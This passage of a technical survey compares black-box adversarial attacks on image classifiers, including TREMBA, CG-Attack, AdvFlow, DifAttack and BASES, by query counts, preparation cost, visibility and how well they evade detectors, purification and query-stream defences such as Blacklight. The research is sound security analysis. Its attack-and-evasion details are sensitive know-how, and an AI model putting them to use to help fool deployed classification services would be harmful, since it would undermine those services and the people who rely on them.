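This rule adds no queries for the failures of the most successful attack, and for each other attack it counts only the failures in excess of that attack's. In targeted attacks on VGG19, TREMBA had the highest success rate, so its average of 853 queries leaves out the 1.5% of images on which it failed. If every failure counted as 50,000 queries, TREMBA would average 1,605 and Trans-P-RGF 2,992, and TREMBA's lead would shrink from a factor of 2.7 to 1.9.

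The rule can also make a competitor look much slower than it usually is. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121 at a budget of 0.05, Trans-P-RGF averaged 1,049 queries and TREMBA 19. Trans-P-RGF failed on 1.9% of the images, and those failures account for 955 of the 1,049. On the images where it succeeded, it averaged about 96 queries. Trans-P-RGF therefore needed about 55 times as many queries as TREMBA when its failures are included, and about 5 times as many when they are left out.

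Leaving failures out of the average favours an attack that fails on the hard images, while including them makes the average depend on the query limit the researchers chose. With a limit of 10,000 instead of 50,000, the same failures would have added 191 queries to the average rather than 955. Huang and Zhang warn that averages can mislead because a few images take very many queries, and they also plot the success rate against the number of queries. These curves avoid the problem, but most later comparisons quote the averages.

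Decision-based attacks such as LGC usually run for a fixed number of queries, so they are measured instead by how small the change to the image has become.

### The same attack in two papers

Differences in how studies count queries can't explain the largest disagreement about TREMBA. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 0.05, TREMBA took 8 to 27 queries in Huang and Zhang's tests and 196 to 332 in Feng and colleagues' tests. The lower figures come from attacks that succeeded on every image, so excluding failed attacks can't have lowered them.

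Both groups also tested NES, which uses no surrogate, and P-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients but no trained generator. Comparing against these two attacks helps narrow down the cause. The table gives the mean number of queries, averaged over each group's four targets.

| Attack | Huang and Zhang | Feng and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 745 | 1,559 | 2.1 |
| P-RGF | 336 | 449 | 1.3 |
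| TREMBA | 16 | 262 | 17 |

NES took about twice as many queries in the second set of tests and failed on 9% to 18% of the images, so either those tests were harder in general or their version of NES was less well tuned. But that explains only a small part of the seventeenfold increase in TREMBA's queries. P-RGF needed only a third more queries, so weaker surrogates alone are unlikely to explain the increase, and the most likely cause is the generator.

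Feng and colleagues probably had to train new generators, because their four targets (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet) were the same four models that Huang and Zhang had used as surrogates. With the original generators, the attacker would have prepared the attack on the target itself. The new tests used only three surrogates at a time and images from ten classes, so the new generators may have had fewer or less varied training images, or may have been less well trained.

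Two of Huang and Zhang's targets were closely related to their surrogates, which might also have helped. But TREMBA still needed only 19 queries on DenseNet121 and 8 on MobileNetV2, neither of which was closely related to a surrogate.

Cai, Song and colleagues independently tested the original generators in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). They used 1,000 images, a somewhat larger perturbation budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) and a limit of 500 queries. TREMBA's untargeted attacks took 2.4 queries on VGG19, 5.9 on DenseNet121 and 7.5 on ResNeXt-50, and succeeded on about 99% or more of the images. Huang and Zhang's low query counts therefore hold up for their own generators, but an attacker who trains a new generator on other surrogates may not do as well.

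The new generators seem to have produced less effective first perturbations than the original ones. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, TREMBA's median ranged from 81 to 131 queries, so the first perturbation failed on more than half of the images. With the original generators, the first perturbation had usually succeeded on VGG19 and MobileNetV2.

### Compared with attacks that need no surrogate

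An attacker gains nothing from a latent space if an attack that needs no preparation takes just as few queries. SignHunter is a good comparison because it searches in pixel space and uses no surrogate. The table shows the untargeted ImageNet results of Feng and colleagues. The first number in each cell is their average query count over successful attacks, and the second is the average over all attacks, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

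| Attack | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 210 / 475 | 139 / 139 | 77 / 137 | 133 / 202 |
| TREMBA | 332 / 332 | 247 / 568 | 196 / 431 | 272 / 535 |
| SignHunter | 278 / 278 | 285 / 285 | 219 / 219 | 316 / 316 |
| AdvFlow | 746 / 1,051 | 695 / 760 | 1,023 / 1,427 | 894 / 967 |

TREMBA needs slightly fewer queries than SignHunter on three of the four networks if we exclude failures, but more on all four if we include them. CG-Attack leads on three networks either way, but on ResNet-18 it leads only if we exclude failures. SignHunter has a lower median than TREMBA on three networks (48 to 72 queries, against 81 to 131), so its good result doesn't depend on how we treat failures.

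AdvFlow, which decodes whole images, took two to five times as many queries as SignHunter on successful attacks. Its results on ImageNet were close to those of SimBA, which took 577 to 1,052 queries. On CIFAR-10, AdvFlow's untargeted attacks took 841 to 1,079 queries, while NATTACK, which searches in pixel space, took 676 to 902. AdvFlow's latent code is as long as the image, and its flow was trained on clean photographs, so it has not learned which changes fool classifiers. A shorter code or a flow that had learned those changes might have saved queries.

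AdvFlow did better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. It took 908 to 1,144 queries on average to produce the label "airplane", compared with 1,569 to 3,233 for NATTACK. Oddly, AdvFlow's averages are almost the same as for its untargeted attacks, although targeted attacks are normally much harder.

Neither original paper compares its attack with Square Attack. According to a timeline by Mahmood and Rathbun, Huang and Zhang left it out because TREMBA appeared online on 17 November 2019, twelve days before Square Attack. Feng and colleagues mention Square Attack in their CG-Attack paper but don't test it. When Yin and colleagues later did, Square Attack beat CG-Attack on most ImageNet targets.

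Collecting published numbers in a survey isn't enough to determine how many queries latent-space attacks save. Mahmood and Rathbun compile results for 20 attacks, including TREMBA and Square Attack, and explain when two papers' success rates are comparable. They didn't rerun the attacks, so their tables include the effects of any differences in surrogates, images and tuning. DifAttack's comparison with CG-Attack on ImageNet has the same weakness because it uses CG-Attack's published figures. Only the query limit and counting rule are the same in both sets of results.

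The choice of competing attack can affect a comparison as much as the choice of images. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to a supposedly weaker attack, and the improved version overturned the claims of a paper whose attack had beaten the original. A hybrid attack that beats a pure pixel-space search may win only because it uses surrogates, so a fair comparison is with a pixel-space search that also uses them.

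### Where the savings come from

A latent-space attack can save queries because it searches fewer dimensions, has learned from surrogate models which directions are useful, or starts with an attempt that is already close to success. Huang and Zhang's results at a perturbation budget of 0.05 help separate these effects. The table shows the range of mean query counts across their four ImageNet targets.

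| Attack | Help from the surrogates | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | None | 640–850 | 5,610–8,003 |
| P-RGF | Gradients during the search | 178–436 | 3,704–6,896 |
| Trans-NES | A prepared starting perturbation | 74–235 | 1,968–3,731 |
| Trans-P-RGF | Both | 44–1,049 | 662–3,192 |
| TREMBA | A trained generator | 8–27 | 224–443 |

NES and Trans-NES run the same search, but Trans-NES starts from a prepared perturbation, so comparing their query counts shows how much that start helps. In untargeted attacks, it cut the average number of queries by 72% to 89%. In targeted attacks, it cut the average by 43% to 69%, but by only 9% to 44% at the smaller perturbation budget of 0.03125. The prepared start helps most when the attack is easy, because the perturbation then often works immediately.

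TREMBA's targeted attacks took 7 to 17 times fewer queries than Trans-NES. Some of this saving may come from a better first perturbation. But TREMBA still averaged several hundred queries, so many images needed a search, and that search must have been much more efficient than one in pixel space.

CG-Attack's median of one query on CIFAR-10 already showed how much it relies on what it learned before querying the target. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, its median was 1 query for VGG-16 and 21 for the other three networks. CG-Attack draws 20 codes per round, so 21 presumably means one initial query and one full round. The attack updates its Gaussian only after a round has failed, so for at least half of the images it succeeded before the target's scores had guided the search.

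Searching fewer dimensions does not guarantee fewer queries. AutoZOOM became much slower with a code of 512 numbers. Cai and colleagues provide further evidence by comparing attacks that search spaces of very different sizes. Their own attack, BASES, searches only 20 numbers.

BASES has no generative model, but it works on a similar principle. The attacker holds 20 surrogates and gives each one a weight. For any set of weights, projected gradient descent finds a perturbation that lowers the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. The weights therefore serve as a latent code, and the optimisation on the surrogates replaces the decoder. The attack runs as follows:

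1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute the perturbation and submit the image.
2. If it fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with its weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
3. Compute a perturbation for each set and submit both images.
4. Keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and move on to another surrogate.

The table shows targeted attacks on VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNeXt-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. ODS and GFCS also use surrogates. ODS chooses changes to the image that should move the surrogate's outputs in varied directions. GFCS follows the surrogate's loss gradient and uses ODS only when that fails.

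| Attack | Numbers searched | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 43–50% | 261–270 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89–95% | 76–101 |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 85–91% | 70–100 |
| BASES | 20 | 96–99.7% | 1.8–3.0 |

ODS and GFCS search equally large spaces, but GFCS succeeded about twice as often with about a third of the queries because it follows the surrogate's loss. TREMBA's training method also did well, since TREMBA roughly matched GFCS even though it searches a larger space and its generator learned from four surrogates, while GFCS had 20.

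Much of BASES's large lead comes from its 20 surrogates. With the surrogates weighted equally, its first perturbation produced the chosen label on 54% of images for VGG19 and 75.5% for DenseNet121. When Cai and colleagues gave BASES only four surrogates, it still did better than TREMBA over the first few queries, but TREMBA reached a higher success rate when allowed more queries.

Another test, on DenseNet121, separates the effect of the starting point from that of the search. The first perturbation had failed on 24.5% of images. Continuing from those perturbations, Square Attack succeeded on only about a third of these images within 500 queries, while BASES succeeded on nearly all of them within 50. The small search space therefore helped well beyond the benefit of the starting point. But BASES also uses its surrogates again before every query, so the test doesn't show how much searching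 in only 20 dimensions would help without them.

This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that Square Attack was the best way to continue from MCG's first perturbation. But their targeted attacks took 784 to 1,455 queries on average, more than Cai and colleagues allowed, so Square Attack may catch up with more queries.

### Modern defended classifiers

The results so far mostly concern classifiers without defences. *RobustBlack* tests untargeted TREMBA, BASES and Square Attack against recent adversarially trained models, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a small perturbation budget of 4/255. TREMBA and BASES used undefended surrogate models. TREMBA fooled an undefended ResNet50 on 89.6% of images. The table gives success rates against defended models.

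| Target | TREMBA | BASES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with standard adversarial training | 3.6% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| Four larger models with stronger adversarial training | 1.1–1.5% | 1.0–1.4% | 8.6–8.9% |

Square Attack succeeded more than four times as often as TREMBA on the first model and about six to eight times as often on the others, even though it was limited to 1,000 queries and TREMBA could use about 4,000. Quadrupling TREMBA's limit raised its success rate on the defended ResNet50 only to 5.2%, so the query limit was not the main reason for its low success rate.

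The likely problem is that the generator had learned patterns that fool an undefended surrogate. In a separate measurement on 1,000 images, *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of defended models agree better with those of other defended models than with those of undefended ones, even across different architectures. Such patterns therefore give little help against a defended target. Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate, so this mismatch doesn't affect it.

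TREMBA had a 49.6% success rate against the defended ImageNet model in Huang and Zhang's tests, using a similarly defended surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It fooled the ResNet50 in *RobustBlack* on only 9.5% of images with the same budget but undefended surrogates. The targets differ, so the surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

Whether defended surrogates help depends on the target. Access to them raised BASES's success rate against one of the strongest models from 1.3% to 12.6%, but using them lowered TREMBA's success rate against the undefended ResNet50 from 89.6% to 67.5%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained has to guess which kind of surrogate to use.

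TREMBA's success rate against the defended ResNet50 rose to 32.7% with a larger perturbation budget of 16/255. But a budget that large allows changes people may notice, so this result is weak evidence of how well TREMBA works when the attack is meant to be inconspicuous.

### What the preparation costs

Query counts leave out everything the attacker does before contacting the target. Training a single TREMBA generator for ImageNet takes 98 million forward passes through the four surrogates, each followed by a backward pass to compute the gradient.

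In targeted attacks on VGG19, TREMBA used an average of 8,914 fewer queries per image than CombOpt, a combinatorial pixel search that uses no surrogate and averaged 9,767 queries. If a training pass took as much effort as a query, the queries saved would make up for TREMBA's training after about 11,000 images. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA saved 479 queries per image, so making up for the training would take more than 200,000 images.

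A query to someone else's service costs more than a pass through a local network, and it may draw attention. At the $2.40 per thousand queries mentioned earlier, 8,914 queries would cost about $21. One generator works for many images and several target classifiers. Training it may therefore be worthwhile for an attacker who wants a few hundred images to get the same target label, but perhaps not for one who wants a different label each time.

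BASES requires no training, but it needs more computation during the attack. Cai and colleagues took 18 seconds on one graphics card to prepare each query with 20 surrogates, 9.6 seconds with 10 and 2.4 seconds with four. Targeted attacks averaged two or three queries, so most images took less than a minute.

Counting calls to all models, not just the target, can reverse the ranking of attacks. *RobustBlack* lists a maximum of 4,000 model calls per image for TREMBA, 2,000 for BASES and 1,000 for Square Attack. The TREMBA figure leaves out the training of its generator. BASES sends by far the fewest queries to the target, but most of its calls go to its own surrogates, so its total is higher than that of Square Attack, a simple pixel search. Suya and colleagues likewise argue that evaluations should account for the attacker's local running time.

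The attacker also needs suitable training images and surrogates. Cai and colleagues could choose from 56 ready-made ImageNet classifiers in one software library. They acknowledge that their method needs a varied set of surrogates, which may not exist for other tasks. For a specialised medical or industrial classifier, collecting images and training surrogates could be the most demanding part of the attack.

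### Tests on commercial services

Commercial image-labelling services are a more realistic target because the attacker doesn't know their architecture, training data or full list of labels. Three of the papers include small tests on such services, all using untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Images | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 10 | 90% | 8 |
| CG-Attack | 20 | 85% | 76 |
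| BASES | 100 | 91% | 2.9 |

These results show that attacks prepared on public classifiers can work on commercial ones. They don't show which attack is best, since the groups used different images and different definitions of success. TREMBA and BASES only had to change the top label, while CG-Attack had to remove the original top three labels from the list. Changing the top label is a weak requirement for a service with overlapping labels, because a switch from "dog" to "mammal" would count. Huang and Zhang found it hard to say that the service's overall answer was wrong in their own example of a successful Trans-NES attack.

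The averages in the TREMBA test depend heavily on how failed attacks are counted. Huang and Zhang report averages of 8 queries for TREMBA, 114 for Trans-NES and 167 for Trans-P-RGF, with a limit of 500 per image. If they used their usual formula, these averages count each failure by the other two methods as 500 queries but leave out TREMBA's single failure. Successful attacks alone would then average eight queries for TREMBA (nine images), about four for Trans-NES (seven images) and little more than one for Trans-P-RGF (six images). On these figures, TREMBA's advantage was that it fooled the service on two or three more images. Counting its own failure as 500 queries would raise its average from 8 to 57.

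CG-Attack's test has a similar limitation. It succeeded on 17 of the 20 images, compared with 14 for SimBA, which uses no surrogate, and 13 for TREMBA. These differences could easily be due to chance. CG-Attack's median of 21 queries again suggests that about half its successes came before it updated its search.

BASES was tested on the largest sample, so its success rate is more reliable. Cai and colleagues compare its 2.9 queries with the 8 that Huang and Zhang reported for TREMBA on the same service, but they didn't rerun TREMBA there. The two papers are more than two years apart, and the service may have changed its classifier since the first.

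## How well latent-space attacks escape notice

Sending few queries is one way to avoid notice, but researchers call attacks stealthy for other reasons too. The word can mean any of four things:

- People don't see that the image has changed.
- A program that screens inputs for adversarial examples doesn't flag it.
- The image still fools the classifier after the service has cleaned it, for example by removing noise.
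- The stream of queries doesn't look like an attack to the service that receives it.

An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, LGC's changes are very hard to see, but it needs thousands of queries per photograph to make them that small.

### What people see

Most comparisons give every attack the same pixel budget, but equal budgets don't make the changes equally visible. Under a budget of 12/255, changing every pixel value by the full amount gives a PSNR of 26.6 dB, while changing only a quarter of them by that amount gives 32.6 dB. The pattern of the changes also affects how visible they are, and Liu and colleagues consider Square Attack's coloured stripes and squares quite perceptible.

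PSNR ignores patterns, so researchers also use measures that take them into account. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window and averages the results. For one window of the original $x$ and the changed image $x'$, it is

$$\frac{2m_xm_{x'}+c_1}{m_x^2+m_{x'}^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2s_{xx'}+c_2}{s_x^2+s_{x'}^2+c_2},$$

where $m$ is the average brightness, $s^2$ the variance and $s_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

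Suppose an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 0.02, SSIM drops to about 0.40. In a patch of leaves with a standard deviation of 0.2, it stays at about 0.97. This matches what people see, since noise is visible on a plain surface and hard to notice in a busy one. But SSIM doesn't account for objects. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can lower SSIM considerably, though nobody would notice the shift, while repainting one small object barely changes the image's average SSIM.

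LPIPS, which compares a neural network's features for the original and altered images, matches human perception better. But it still measures the difference from the original, which a person looking at a submitted image usually doesn't have. A natural-looking change to a face may go unnoticed despite a high LPIPS score, and a faint artificial pattern may look wrong even if its score is low.

FID compares whole sets of images and can't score a single one. If an attack returned the original photographs in a different order, FID would be zero, even though every photograph had been replaced with a different one. Garcia and colleagues note that FID also lacks studies with human judges.

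These measures can give conflicting results for the same attack. For example, Garcia and colleagues' coarser search grids greatly improved FID but not LPIPS. Whether an attack counts as less visible therefore depends on the measure used.

### Latent changes without a pixel budget

In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) argue that changing an image's latent code makes a pixel budget unnecessary. They train a GAN whose generator encodes an image and decodes an altered version. The generator's loss rewards a wrong label and penalises the average pixel difference from the original, but sets no maximum.

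On MNIST, the altered digits had an average SSIM of 0.85 for untargeted attacks and 0.78 for targeted ones. The PSNR was 21.7 and 17.1 dB, which corresponds to substantial pixel changes, typically 0.08 and 0.14. A pixel-space attack with a budget of 0.1 keeps the PSNR at 20 dB or higher, so the targeted GAN images changed more than such an attack could change them. SSIM may understate the changes on MNIST, because most of each image is plain black and raises the score if it stays black.

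Shukla and Banerjee claim that their GAN attack achieves a high degree of visual realism compared with pixel-based attacks, but they report neither SSIM nor PSNR for the two pixel-space attacks in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 5.7%, while the GAN reduced it to 12.4% with perturbations that they report as averaging 0.016. If that average is a typical change per pixel value, as the corresponding MNIST figures suggest, the pixel-space attack did more damage with smaller changes, which is evidence against their claim.

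A more basic problem with the success rates is that the classifier under attack is the GAN's own discriminator, which is trained to mislabel the generator's images. This training also makes it less accurate on clean images. In the untargeted MNIST experiments, it classified only 86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99% for a separately trained network. The experiment shows that a generator and a classifier can be trained together to use a hidden signal, which is much easier than fooling an independent classifier.

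A latent change can badly distort an image. Shukla and Banerjee's baseline moves an autoencoder's code toward another class until the label changes. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 91.6% of the time, but SSIM was only about 0.01. Shukla and Banerjee attribute the high success rate to the poor image quality.

So far, human judgments offer little evidence that latent-space attacks escape notice. Participants mistook LTA's images for originals about as rarely as they did those of a pixel-space attack. But that test had only eight participants, and LTA doesn't keep strictly to its pixel budget, so the result is weak evidence about TREMBA or CG-Attack.

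Liu and colleagues claim that DifAttack++ images have visual quality comparable to competing attacks, and they support this with examples. Their images look cleaner than MCGSquare's in these examples. All the attacks had the same budget of 12/255, so the difference plausibly comes from the pattern of the changes. But a few examples can't establish how often people would notice the changes, and selected images may not be typical.

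### Detectors that examine the image

A detector looks for statistical differences between adversarial and ordinary images, including ones too faint for people to see. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) tested whether AdvFlow, an attack that searches the latent space of a flow trained on clean images, is harder to detect than NATTACK, which uses a similar search in pixel space. They compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

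They used three detectors, each of which reads the internal features of a ResNet-34 classifier:

- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates how quickly an image's neighbours multiply with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the distance takes in four times as many points, and in a solid block eight times as many. Adversarial examples should have a higher local dimension if they lie off the data manifold.
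- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread. If a feature averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 is four standard deviations away.
- Res-Flow does something similar but uses a normalising flow to describe the spread, since real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution.

Each detector feeds its measurements into a simple classifier that learns to separate adversarial images from clean and slightly noisy ones. Without the noisy images, a detector could learn to flag any disturbance. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the detectors on a tenth of the data and tested them on the rest.

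The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) in per cent. This is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The middle column shows an ablation in which AdvFlow's flow has random weights.

| Test | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
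| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.7 | 84.4 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 99.5 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.9 | 99.4 | 67.0 |
| SVHN, LID | 57.7 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.2 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

On CIFAR-10, two detectors almost always recognised NATTACK's images but ranked AdvFlow's correctly only about two times in three. The difference was much smaller on SVHN, where LID detected AdvFlow's images slightly better than NATTACK's.

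The explanation is convincing because the same search through an untrained flow produced images that were easier to detect than NATTACK's in every test. Searching a flow's code therefore doesn't make images harder to detect unless the flow has learned about clean images. TREMBA and CG-Attack learn their decoders from surrogates' mistakes instead, so there is no reason to assume that they share AdvFlow's advantage.

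The detectors' training data included AdvFlow's adversarial examples, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain AdvFlow's result either. But the detectors could only learn to combine measurements that other researchers had already designed. A detector that used measurements designed for flow-based attacks might do better.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also encoded both attacks' images with the flow and found that AdvFlow's codes stayed closer to those of the clean images. This is weaker evidence, because AdvFlow searches near the clean code in that same flow. Encoding the images with a different generative model would have been a more independent test.

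In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *AdvFlow*, one reviewer found the evidence on detection unconvincing because the submitted version tested only one detector and one competing attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues added detectors, and the reviewer raised the paper's rating. The final version still compares AdvFlow only with NATTACK, so it doesn't show whether AdvFlow is harder to detect than other attacks, such as SimBA or Square Attack.

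AdvFlow's images were harder to detect, but they also required more queries. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvFlow averaged 949 queries, about four times NATTACK's 238, counting only images on which all the attacks in the comparison succeeded. The extra queries make the attack easier to notice for a service that watches its query stream.

### What remains after cleaning

A service can clean every image before classifying it, rather than reject suspicious ones. In the March 2026 revision of *DifAttack++*, Liu and colleagues tested three cleaning methods. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. NRP (Neural Representation Purifier) uses a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. DiffPure adds random noise to obscure the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural image.

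Liu and colleagues took adversarial images made against an undefended ResNet-18, cleaned them and classified them again. The table shows how often the untargeted attacks still succeeded. "Clean start" is the open-set variant of DifAttack++, and "transferred start" is the closed-set variant.

| Attack | Bit-depth reduction | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 38.0% | 28.9% | 12.6% |
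| SimBA | 14.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% |
| NES | 21.0% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| NATTACK | 45.0% | 34.9% | 24.0% |
| DifAttack | 46.5% | 41.5% | 28.5% |
| DifAttack++, clean start | 88.8% | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| MCGSquare | 72.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| DifAttack++, transferred start | 92.0% | 43.5% | 69.5% |

After diffusion cleaning, the four pixel-space attacks without surrogates succeeded on 12.6% to 24.0% of images. DifAttack++ succeeded on 40.4% when it started from the clean image and on 69.5% when it started from a transferred perturbation. MCGSquare, which also starts from a surrogate-based perturbation but then searches in pixel space, reached 65.5%. A good starting perturbation from surrogates evidently helps an adversarial image survive cleaning more than the choice of search space does.

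The original DifAttack shows little benefit from decoding through a network, as it did only 4.5 percentage points better than NATTACK after diffusion cleaning. DifAttack++ improved on this even with a clean start. Liu and colleagues suggest that its adversarial features become part of the image's structure, so cleaning can't remove them without damaging the image.

There are simpler possible explanations. The revised attack draws its noise on a grid with a quarter of the image's width and height and then enlarges it, which should favour coarse patterns. These should survive DiffPure better because the noise DiffPure adds hides fine detail first. But coarse patterns aren't enough alone, since SignHunter also changes whole blocks of pixels and kept only 12.6% of its success. Surrogates aren't enough either, since BASES, whose perturbations come entirely from surrogates, kept the least, at 8.6%.

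The stopping rule may also matter. DifAttack++'s published algorithm continues until the wrong class leads by 5 in the classifier's raw scores. If competing attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, their images would be closer to the decision boundary and easier to push back across it. This is consistent with the results for bit-depth reduction, which undid most of the successes of NES and SimBA even though rounding pixel values is a mild change.

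A purifier may also damage a clean photograph enough that the classifier mislabels it, and such an error would count as a surviving attack. With DiffPure, these errors probably account for less than a tenth of the images, because BASES rarely survived. They could account for much more with NRP, because every attack in the table had a survival rate between 28.9% and 45.4%.

Liu and colleagues report an average of 43.7% for DifAttack++ with a clean start over the three cleaning methods and an adversarially trained target, but the four entries (40.4%, 45.4%, 88.8% and 64.5%) average 59.8%. If the entries are right, this variant was about as resilient as MCGSquare, whose four entries average 60.6%.

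Cleaning finished images is also easier to test than to deploy as a defence, because a real service would clean every query. The attacker would then see scores for cleaned images and could adjust to them. When Yin and colleagues applied JPEG compression to every query, the pixel-space searches adapted to it, but CG-Attack seems to have adapted less easily because its perturbations are learned.

### Defences that watch the query stream

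A service can also look for attacks by comparing the images it receives. An attacker who repeatedly adjusts one photograph sends many near-duplicates, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that, for three attacks on ImageNet images, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

Comparing every new image with millions of stored ones would take too long. Blacklight, the defence that Li and colleagues designed, therefore reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

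1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, so that 110 and 118 count as the same.
2. Arrange the values in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbours (20 for CIFAR-10).
3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, whose output changes completely if any of its input changes. The service mixes in a secret value so that an attacker can't predict the result.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
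5. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any earlier query.

Near-duplicates share most of their runs after rounding, so their fingerprints overlap. Switching accounts doesn't help the attacker because the defence compares queries from all accounts.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four datasets, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On ImageNet, it detected the two score-based attacks after an average of 2 or 3 queries, two label-only attacks after 6 or 7, and Boundary Attack, a slower label-only method, after 48. It flagged at least 94.9% of each attack's ImageNet queries. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images raised a false alarm.

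None of the five attacks searches a latent space, so these figures don't directly measure how well Blacklight would detect TREMBA or CG-Attack. There is good reason to expect it to work, because TREMBA, CG-Attack, AdvFlow and DifAttack keep every query within the budget around one photograph. Any two queries therefore look nearly identical to a person, differing by at most $2\varepsilon$ at any pixel value, or 16 steps out of 255 for a budget of 8/255.

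Fingerprints are more sensitive to pixel changes than people are, however, and a small change to a latent code can alter thousands of pixels together. Whether the fingerprints still match depends on how much the decoded image changes from one draw to the next. NES offers a partial comparison because it also changes every pixel value in each query, and Blacklight flagged 97.6% of the queries from the score-based version of NES on ImageNet. Decoded images could differ from one another more than NES queries do, so only a direct test would show whether their fingerprints match.

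Attacks that decode whole images without a pixel limit can vary their queries more. LGC gradually moves back toward the original photograph, so its later queries should become more alike. ATLAS-AL doesn't start from a photograph, and its queries may show quite different pictures.

### Very short attacks

When an attack sends fewer queries, a defence that monitors the query stream has less to compare. Li and colleagues simulated this by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each of their recorded attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often Blacklight detected these shortened attacks.

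| Attack | 500 queries | 100 | 50 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| NES, labels only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 90% | 89% | 48% |
| ECO, a combinatorial search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HSJA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Cutting an attack from thousands of queries to 50 therefore did almost nothing to help it avoid detection. Even at 10 queries, Blacklight caught three of the five attacks more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had perfect gradients and used projected gradient descent. This attacker needed only about three queries on average, and Blacklight still detected 81% of the attacks.

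The simulation probably makes detection harder than it would be for a real short attack, because queries taken from distant points in a long search should differ more than successive ones. TREMBA samples all its queries close to one latent code. Averaging only 20 or 100 queries makes an attack much more efficient, but it probably wouldn't hide the attack from a defence like Blacklight.

A detector that looks for near-duplicate queries misses an attack that succeeds on its first query, because there is no earlier image to match. In CG-Attack's untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, at least half of the successful attacks needed only one query. These attacks escape because the perturbation transferred from the surrogates, not because latent-space queries look harmless. The attacker must also not have checked how the target labels the clean photograph, since that check would leave a near-duplicate in the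 record.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that researchers have found ways to evade several similarity-based defences, including Blacklight. Looser matching would catch more disguised queries but also flag more harmless ones, such as the long runs of nearly identical frames that a security camera sends.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check. Their defence first groups similar queries, then examines how the classifier's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on the scores for earlier ones, so the scores should be related. The scores for successive camera frames should show no such pattern. The defence reached a detection rate of 1.00 against Boundary Attack, HSJA, SimBA and Square Attack, with a false positive rate of at most 0.06. For the best competing defence, the figures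 were 0.97 and 0.42.

TREMBA and CG-Attack also use earlier scores to choose later queries, so the same check could in principle detect them. It would have less evidence when an attack succeeds within its first batch, before any score has influenced the search. A false positive rate of 0.06 may also be too high for a busy service, since it could mean flagging up to 6 of every 100 harmless sequences.
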